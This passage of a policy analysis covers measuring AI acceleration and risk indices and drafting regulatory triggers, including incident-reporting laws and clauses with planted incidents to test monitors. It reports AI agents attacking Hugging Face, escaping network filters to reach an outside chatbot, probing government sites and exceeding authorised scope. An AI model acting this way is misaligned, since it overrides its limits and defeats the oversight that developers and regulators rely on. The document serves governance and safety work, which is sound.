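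Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was only 61 days older, so they compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5 instead. The score rose 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The baseline, measured between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well short of the rule's threshold of five.

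The scores were read off a chart, so each could be slightly wrong, and the underlying tests have errors of their own. Suppose the scores for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview could each be off by up to two points. The true rise would then be between 12 and 20 points, and the ratio between 2.0 and 3.3. That whole range is clearly below a fivefold threshold, but its low end only just reaches a twofold one. If the two baseline scores could be off by the same amount, the range widens to between 1.6 and 4.4, which is still below fivefold but too wide to say with confidence that progress had doubled.

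Short gaps between releases make these errors much worse. A four-point error in the rise changes the annual rate by 4 points if the models came out a year apart, by 11 if they came out 134 days apart, and by 24 if they came out 61 days apart. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of 3.29, but the same two-point errors could put the ratio anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8. The rule's three-month minimum is therefore sensible.

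Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a rule has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each release, a company that releases ten models a year has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that year. A regulator can reduce this risk by running more tests after a first alarm and acting only if they confirm it.

#### How the rule can miss an acceleration

The fivefold rule is much more likely to miss a real acceleration than to raise a false alarm. With the baseline above, a company would have to gain more than 20 points in three months to cross the threshold. That is more than Anthropic's models gained in nearly a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule also detects acceleration late, because a new model's score reflects work that people and older models did before it existed. Any help it gives researchers appears only in its successors'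 scores. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they want a minimum that every company could agree to. A regulator who wants an early warning would need a lower threshold and a more precise measurement.

Companies can also affect the result by choosing when to release a model. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 46 days later with the same score, the ratio would have fallen from 2.66 to just under two. Anterola and colleagues would ideally use the date a model becomes available inside the company, and they suggest outside audits if companies delay releases to avoid the threshold. Without those internal dates, the ratio could fail to show faster progress at a company that shares its strongest models with its own researchers but not with the public.

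A high ratio doesn't show why progress accelerated either; a company might have bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power rose at the same time and whether scores on AI research tasks improved especially fast. They add that faster progress might justify safeguards whatever its cause, because defences against misuse would have less time to catch up. That is right for misuse, but the cause matters more if the concern is that AI systems are taking over the work of building their successors.

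#### Using more than two points

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used scores for many models and estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, lower than the 2.66 for Mythos Preview alone. A two-point comparison tends to give a high rate when it ends at a model with an unusually large jump.

The choice of models affects METR's figure too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks these later internal models also make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone could still argue that from the public models alone.

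A jump and a lasting acceleration call for different responses. After a jump of nine points, a regulator has lost about seven months at the old rate, but the next nine points will take as long as before. If the rate has doubled, they will take half as long, and every later deadline will keep moving closer. Scores from two models aren't enough to tell these cases apart, because a line through two points always fits perfectly. That takes at least two or three later models, and leaving out unreleased ones can hide an acceleration for months.

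The baseline may also be too low. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but says that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were a fifth higher than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Allowing for such problems, METR put the overall acceleration somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times. It also warned that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

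Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling. METR's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes two, so the index can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the uncertainty is skewed in the way usual for a ratio, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above two. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the full report indicates that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She may be right, but the benchmark trend alone doesn't establish this, and Anthropic redacted much of the other evidence.

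Small differences between published growth rates deserve even less weight. OpenAI puts its progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch index, while Epoch's figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so they can't show that OpenAI has accelerated or is moving faster than the rest of the industry.

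### Composite scores and record highs

A regulator who follows many companies may prefer one number for each type of risk. Concordia AI's first quarterly monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, offers this for models from 15 developers. Its Risk Index combines a capability score, which measures what a model could help someone do, with a safety score, which measures behavior such as refusing harmful requests. The index rises when models become more capable and falls when their safety scores improve.

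Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index so far had risen by 38 per cent for biology, 50 per cent for loss of control, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemistry. Readers need to know what went into these figures before using them to justify a rule.

The same rise in a risk index can have different causes. Suppose an index multiplies a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests that it answers. A model with a capability score of 50 that answers 40 per cent of harmful requests gets a risk score of 20. The risk score rises by 38 per cent if capability goes up to 69, or if the model starts to answer 55 per cent of harmful requests. A regulator can't tell from the index alone whether to seek better protection against theft, which more capable models might need, or better filters, which would address weaker refusals. This formula is invented, but any index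 that combines the two scores has the same problem.

A composite score can also hide danger. If capability rises from 50 to 80 and the share of harmful requests answered falls from 40 to 25 per cent, a hypothetical risk score that multiplies the two stays at 20. That may be a fair summary for a model that the public can use only through a company's filters, but it is a poor one for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals. It is also misleading for a model that could escape control inside a company, where refusing outsiders' harmful requests offers little protection.

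The safety score depends heavily on the choice of test. On one set of harmful questions in Concordia AI's report, 40 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the time. On another set, which covered biology, only 15 per cent of the same models did. For loss of control, the report uses honesty as one of its indicators because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Dishonesty is a reasonable warning sign, but a less honest model isn't necessarily better at escaping control.

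Percentage changes in these indices are also confusing because the indices have no natural zero. A rise from 40 to 60 is a 50 per cent increase. If the designers had added 50 points to every score, the same change would be a rise from 90 to 110, or 22 per cent, and the models would rank the same. A 50 per cent rise in a risk index therefore doesn't mean that the probability of harm, or the expected harm, has risen by half.

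#### Why records keep rising

Concordia AI's headline figures track the highest score so far, which can rise or stay level but never fall. The AI Security Institute's charts also include lines for the best model to date. This is useful for showing what the most capable model can do, but it is a bad way to judge whether models are generally becoming more dangerous.

The expected record score on a benchmark rises as more models are tested, even if the typical model doesn't improve. If scores follow a normal distribution with no upward trend, the best of 10 models will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 will be 2.2 above it. For example, if models average 40 points on a risk index with a standard deviation of 12, the expected record is about 58 after 10 models and 67 after 50, a rise of about 15 per cent.

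This effect could explain some of Concordia AI's figures but probably not all of them. If scores were normally distributed and the number of models had grown from 10 to 50, chance alone could produce a 17 per cent rise like the one for chemistry if the standard deviation were a little under two-fifths of the mean. The 38 per cent rise for biology would require a standard deviation about three times the mean, which is implausible for scores that can't be negative. A 50 per cent rise would be impossible under these assumptions. At least one of the increases was probably real, though chance could produce larger jumps if the scores had more extreme outliers than a normal distribution.

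A single unusual model can also set a record. Concordia AI found that the GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk in all four areas, while loss-of-control risk rose sharply in xAI's Grok models. In the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families, cyber, biological and chemical risk rose early and then fell. A trend line that shows only record scores would hide those declines. Using the 50 per cent rise to argue for stricter rules on every developer would overlook the report's evidence that risk trends differed between developers.

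Record scores matter for misuse because an attacker needs only one dangerous model and can choose the most dangerous one available. Even then, a regulator should check that people can still get the model. A record stays on the chart after a company withdraws a model or fixes its safeguards, so a regulator can't use it to tell whether a rule has worked and would need the current scores of the models people use.

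Record scores also tend to be partly luck. If half of the variance in scores comes from chance, a model that scored 2.2 standard deviations above the mean should average only about 1.1 above it on new tests of the same kind. Testers should therefore give a record-breaking model new questions before anyone acts on the result. If the second score is also high, the record is much better evidence of a real change.

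### A checklist for reading a trend

A regulator considering a cheap measure should look first for errors that hide danger, because such a measure can be worthwhile despite many false alarms. Errors that exaggerate danger deserve more attention when the measure is expensive.

| What to ask for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Growth rates from at least two starting years | A long window can hide a recent acceleration, and a short one can exaggerate it |
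| The number of tasks near the threshold | A curve extended beyond its data often exaggerates ability |
| Scores with cheating counted as failure and as success | Counting it as failure can hide ability, and counting it as success can exaggerate it |
| A constant set-up for the trend and the best set-up for the level of danger | Changing tools between models can exaggerate growth, and basic tools hide ability |
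| An audit for faulty and leaked questions | Faulty questions can hide ability, and leaked ones exaggerate it |
| An interval for the growth rate, with unreleased models included | Two models can give a rate that is far too high or too low, and leaving out internal models can hide an acceleration |
| Separate capability and safety scores | Better refusals can hide growing ability |
| The number of models tested and their typical score, as well as the record | Testing more models can exaggerate the rise in risk |

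## Writing the rule that a crossed threshold triggers

A trend can pass every check in that table and still change nothing, because no one has to act on a measurement unless a rule requires it. Whoever writes that rule must decide who measures, what companies report, how to confirm a first signal, what happens if the result stays unclear, who has to act and by what date, and how the required action ends. The arrangements in place in late 2026 focus on reporting and leave most of the other decisions to the companies.

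| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | What companies must do | Strongest official power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force; the Code is a voluntary way to comply | Set measurable risk tiers, evaluate models, report incidents | The European Commission can request a model's restriction or recall |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Fines of up to $1 million |
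| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reports | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Enforcement by the attorney general and the emergency agency |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Promise internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | None |
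| China's emergency-response guidelines | Issued in September 2025; not binding | Plan for, monitor and respond to incidents | None under the guidelines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement | Nothing | None |

### Who measures

California lets each large developer set the thresholds for its own models and test against them. The EU's Code of Practice also lets each company choose its own risk tiers, but it is stricter about what they must contain. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the tiers must be measurable, refer to what models can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached.

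Developers have the best access to their models, but measuring involves many choices, and a developer that loses money when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to make those choices in its own favour. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 to over 270 hours depending only on how the testers counted cheating. A company could stay below a threshold between those figures without falsifying anything.

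Illinois will require an annual audit by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which mostly rely on companies to report their own compliance. The audits are an improvement, but they don't start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Confirming that a company followed its own framework also doesn't show that the framework's thresholds are in the right place.

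A stronger option is to move the judgement outside the company. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers to adapt. Under it, a company committee and an outside organisation review the test report and make the final decision on which dangerous capabilities they can rule out.

Governments could give that job to a public institute, but most such institutes can only advise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no leading developer. Almost every evaluation body it identified lacked the power to act on its results, and only 22 per cent of the provisions it mapped were in binding law. The British institute also lacks the power to act on its results. One argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies will probably give more access to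 testers who can't punish them, but the separation works only if another body has to respond to the results.

A company can also tune a model to a published test, whoever runs it. If it wants a low score on a biology test, it can remove the test's topics from the training data, and the model may still help with closely related ones. An evaluator can check for this by keeping half of the questions secret. Suppose a model gets 45 per cent of 100 public questions right and 62 per cent of 100 equally difficult secret ones. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

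### What companies must report

American states mainly require companies to submit incident reports. IRMI, a publisher of risk-management guidance, says a report in New York must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. To tell whether a rise in reports comes from more incidents or better searching, a regulator would also need to know how many runs the company searched and what share of planted incidents it detected.

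A new Illinois law requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These summaries cover the months before a release, when a regulator would otherwise learn least. The law also creates confidential reporting channels and protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which gives officials a source other than the company's management.

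The legal definitions of an incident have a more serious gap. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) find in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only event that counts without confirmed harm is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls.

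A rule triggered by actual harm comes too late for biological risk. A developer can see that its model helped someone with a dangerous request, but the harm would happen months later and somewhere else. Gomez and colleagues prefer a short list of events that companies must report whatever the outcome: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of a single case of smallpox.

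They also found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses, as aviation does. One objection to such a rule is that officials who receive hundreds of reports about trivial events will stop reading them closely (alarm fatigue). A regulator can reduce this problem by collecting all the reports but investigating only when their number rises unusually.

Suppose an agency averages ten near-miss reports a month, from unrelated incidents. If it investigates any month with 16 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every 20 months, and if the true rate doubles, the agency will investigate in the first month 84 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 20 reports cuts false alarms to about one every 24 years, but the agency then catches a doubling in its first month only about half the time.

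Related incidents would distort this calculation if they were counted separately. The EU's rules on technology failures in banking require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues recommend the same for AI. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would then count as one incident. The agency would also need reports from a long period to establish what a normal month looks like, which is a good reason to start collecting them early.

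### Confirming a first signal

METR's draft policy keeps repeated testing practical by splitting it into two stages. Developers run quick benchmarks on every leading model, and any model that scores too high gets a full evaluation. They repeat the full evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a model uses four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last one evaluated.

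Models keep improving while a warning is being confirmed. At 15 index points a year, a four-week check uses up just over one point of safety margin, and a nine-month laboratory trial uses up more than 11. Half-yearly tests and a six-month response already require a margin of 15 points, so a rule that did nothing until the trial ended would need about 26 points and would have to be triggered 21 months before the danger arrived. A low-burden measure should therefore take effect at the first signal, while the trial is still running.

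Before anyone sees a result, the regulator should specify what will count as confirmation, including the number of participants, the comparison group and the size of effect that matters. Anthropic lowered its threshold for critical failures between two of its biology trials. The change happened to make no difference, but a company that can change a threshold after seeing a result could reverse the outcome.

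### When the answer stays unclear

Many results will be inconclusive, so what the rule requires by default may matter more than the threshold. If nothing happens until someone proves danger, each week of delay in testing gives the company another week of unrestricted sales. Requiring safeguards until someone rules the danger out makes delay cost the company money, which gives it a reason to pay for a good test. The company also has most of the evidence, which is another reason to put the burden of proof on it.

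METR's draft treats a capability as present if the reviewers can't rule it out. It also requires the company to halt frontier development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting an evaluation, that its security matches the model's capabilities. The EU's Code has a milder rule, under which a company may proceed only if it judges the systemic risk acceptable. The three state laws set no default and leave the matter to each company's framework.

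A strict default could become permanent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 exceeded all six cutoff scores that the company had used to rule out its higher biological threshold, and later models will exceed them too. If every failed rule-out triggered a halt, developers would soon have to stop work on almost every new model, whether or not it was dangerous. The default should therefore be a measure that society could tolerate for a long time with little harm, such as narrow filters or better protection of the weights. A halt of a few weeks is reasonable when it is unclear whether the developer can still shut its agents down.

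### Who must act, and by when

California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In California and Illinois, the limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Code sets a limit of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. These deadlines bind companies but don't require officials to decide anything by a set date.

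A reporting deadline is of limited use if the countdown starts only when the company notices the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the attack ended on 13 July and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. A 72-hour deadline starting then would have expired ten days after the attack ended. A rule that sets a deadline therefore also needs to require the company to show that its monitors work.

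Fines are a weak incentive for the developers that face the strictest duties in the state laws. Those duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That is more than $1.3 million a day, so California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than a day's revenue. New York may prove more flexible, because its law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk says the office can also accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of the state's own.

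The European Commission has the strongest formal power. Since August 2026, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 has allowed it to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a provider that refuses. But the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to use these powers when a model crosses a particular threshold.

China's guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risk as well. Chinese central regulators acted without either in early 2026, when they quickly restricted an AI agent called OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of worries about data security. Other governments could likewise stop using a product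 without waiting for a new law.

The White House Accord sets deadlines but no thresholds. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. If the auditor found a dangerous model, only a committee of the company's own board would have a duty to respond.

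#### Pledges rewritten as the thresholds came near

Until governments have such duties, much depends on what companies have promised. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published safety policies, of which nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. The other four companies with conditions for halting development, Magic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA, are not among the nine leading developers that the institute grades.

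In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, the dangerous models still get built, and the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

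This is a good argument about misuse, since an attacker can turn to whichever company has not paused. It is weaker for loss of control. If Anthropic's own agents were about to escape from its servers, a pause would prevent it whatever its rivals did. The argument also supports a binding rule for every developer, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. They quote METR's policy director, who feared that without "binary thresholds" the danger could grow so gradually that nobody would respond.

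Three months later, Anthropic also rewrote its higher biological threshold, which many models already met on a literal reading. A company should be able to correct a badly written rule, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed the rule to fix a mistake or to avoid what the rule requires. METR's draft requires that a committee approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect and that the company publish a record of changes. A regulator could also require that a new threshold apply only to models whose training starts after the change, so that no company can rewrite the rule for a model it has already built.

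Some companies now say they would support a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would decide.

### Ending the measure

The United States has already restricted two AI models through an improvised government order, without a published rule. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

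The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same vulnerabilities. If the company's own account is right, the order restricted one model for an ability that its users could easily get elsewhere. A comparison with existing models would have shown this before the order went out.

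Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, and did not say how Anthropic could get the order lifted. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Other developers could not learn from the case what to avoid, and outsiders could not judge whether the government would treat those developers the same way.

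The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Government testers examined the safeguards, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. It sensibly relaxed them in stages. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

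A written rule could have kept that speed and included a way to end the measure. A fixed expiry date forces officials to reconsider the measure but lets a company wait for it to lapse. An exit test rewards a company for fixing the problem but can leave it restricted indefinitely if the test is impossible to pass. The two work best together, with the company able to end the measure early by passing the test and officials required to give public reasons for any extension.

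### Incidents that cross borders

A model made in one country can cause harm in many others, whose governments may have no access to the developer's records. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Assessors first check whether AI contributed and whether the incident falls in an excluded field, such as military use. The three events on the short list require immediate escalation. For other incidents, assessors combine related ones and rate the harm on a five-level scale. They then ask whether containing the incident requires other countries' help, whether it does irreversible damage abroad, and whether it is a near miss that reveals a wider weakness.

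Applied to ten real cases, the criteria led to five escalations, two lower-level alerts and three dismissals. One case, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, was dismissed because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That seems the wrong result for an early-warning system, because investigators may need months to establish whether a suspect used a model, and other countries could check for similar requests in the meantime. The criteria already allow for degrees of confidence about AI's role, so a provisional alert that lapses if investigators find no link would fit them easily.

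The term "loss of developer control" also needs a definition. It could include the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI did not know at the time what its agents were doing. A narrower definition would exclude the attack because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew. The broader definition is better for early warning, because a company can't contain an escape it doesn't know about.

Gomez and colleagues both designed the criteria and applied them to ten cases, and they accept that other assessors might reach different judgements. Because all ten cases were notable enough to enter the public record, they can't show how many harmless events the criteria would escalate in daily use.

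### The triggers that have fired

Some companies have acted because a model might have reached a threshold they had set in advance. In other cases, they acted because of an incident or an unexpected finding.

| Date | Who acted | What set it off | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Planned threshold: weapons capability of Claude Opus 4 | Stronger security and misuse safeguards, known as ASL-3 |
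| July 2025 | OpenAI | Planned threshold: biological capability of ChatGPT agent | Biological safeguards for a High rating |
| June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Outside report: a way round Fable 5's safeguards | Licence requirement for foreign users |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Planned threshold: cyber capability of GPT-6 Astra | A pause in internal work that lacked stronger controls |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Incident: the attack on Hugging Face | A two-week pause in some training |
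| September 2026 | OpenAI | Incident: an agent's escape from network limits | A pause in training and tool use for its most capable models |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Internal tests: GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope | No public release in October |

In the two 2025 cases, Anthropic and OpenAI activated safeguards as a precaution. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company delayed its product for long, which may be why they followed the rule. These cases show that companies will keep a promise to add safeguards without proof of danger, but they are poor evidence that a company would keep a promise to stop.

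OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a complete trigger. Under the company's framework, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), and began a restricted release two days later. The process had a threshold, a default response while the rating was uncertain, and a confirmation within 25 days. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

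The pauses over loss of control, by contrast, followed incidents. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes the two-week pause that followed the July attack. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most work on its most capable models. The Associated Press links that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. The company said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and only OpenAI can judge whether that condition is met.

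GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A test result prompted the decision to shelve it, but Reuters didn't connect that result to any threshold OpenAI had published, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would shelve another model with the same result.

All three planned thresholds concerned misuse, and both incidents concerned loss of control. Seven cases, most of them from one company, are too few to establish a pattern, and the list leaves out any threshold that should have led to action but didn't. The difference still makes sense, because companies' thresholds for loss of control mostly concern sabotage and faster research, so an agent that breaks out of a test may not cross any of them.

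### A clause for each risk

The numbers in these two clauses are illustrative, and a legislature would have to adjust them to its own costs. The biological clause separates measures that a regulator can easily reverse from the publication of weights.

1. Indicator: an evaluator appointed by the regulator tests each leading model with its safeguards off, before release and every six months afterwards. The clause applies if the model scores above the level that the regulator has set for ruling out serious help with a biological weapon. The evaluator keeps half of the questions secret.
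2. Default action: within seven days, and in any case before release, the developer filters dangerous requests and protects the model against theft. It does not publish the weights.
3. Confirmation: the regulator completes a controlled planning trial within three months. If people with the model write clearly better plans, a laboratory trial follows within another nine. Both trials include people with some laboratory experience, and both are large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of success.
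4. Deadline: the regulator publishes a decision within 14 days of each result. If a result is late or unclear, the default action continues.
5. Expiry: all the measures lapse after 13 months. The regulator can renew the filters by giving public reasons, but can renew the hold on weights only if most of the laboratory trial's interval lies above a doubling. Any trial whose whole interval lies below a doubling ends the measures early. Time during which the developer withholds access does not count.

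The regulator should also lift the hold on weights if an equally capable open model appears elsewhere, since the hold would then prevent very little harm. Defences for that situation, such as controls on DNA synthesis, need a separate trigger set at a lower score.

For loss of control, the clause has to work inside the company and without waiting for harm.

1. Indicator: an agent goes beyond its permissions and either reaches a system that belongs to someone else or hides its actions from the developer's monitors. The clause also applies if the developer fails a regular drill in which it must find and shut down all running copies of a model.
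2. Default action: the developer reports the event within 24 hours of learning of it, preserves the records, and stops all runs of that model with the same permissions.
3. Confirmation: within 30 days, outside investigators rerun the event with any fault in the set-up corrected. They also plant 50 invented incidents in the developer's records to test its monitors.
4. Deadline: the regulator decides within seven days of their report. The runs resume if the agents stay within their permissions and the monitors catch at least 33 of the 50 planted incidents. If the agents repeat the behaviour, or the monitors catch 17 or fewer, the limit continues until the developer passes both tests. If the result is unclear, the limit continues while the investigators plant a larger batch.
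5. Expiry: the limit lapses after 90 days unless the regulator renews it with public reasons. If the developer cannot show that it could shut its agents down, the regulator can halt training for 30 days at a time.

With 50 planted incidents, catching 33 puts the whole 95 per cent interval for the detection rate above one half, and catching 17 puts it below. One half is a low standard, and to show that its monitors catch more than 80 per cent of incidents, a company would need them to catch at least 46 of the 50.

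The loss-of-control clause could discourage companies from looking for incidents, because finding one stops their work. The planted incidents partly correct this, since a company that doesn't look will fail the test. A legislature could also adopt the principle in the EU's Code that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It could set the fine for concealing an incident well above the cost of a 90-day limit.
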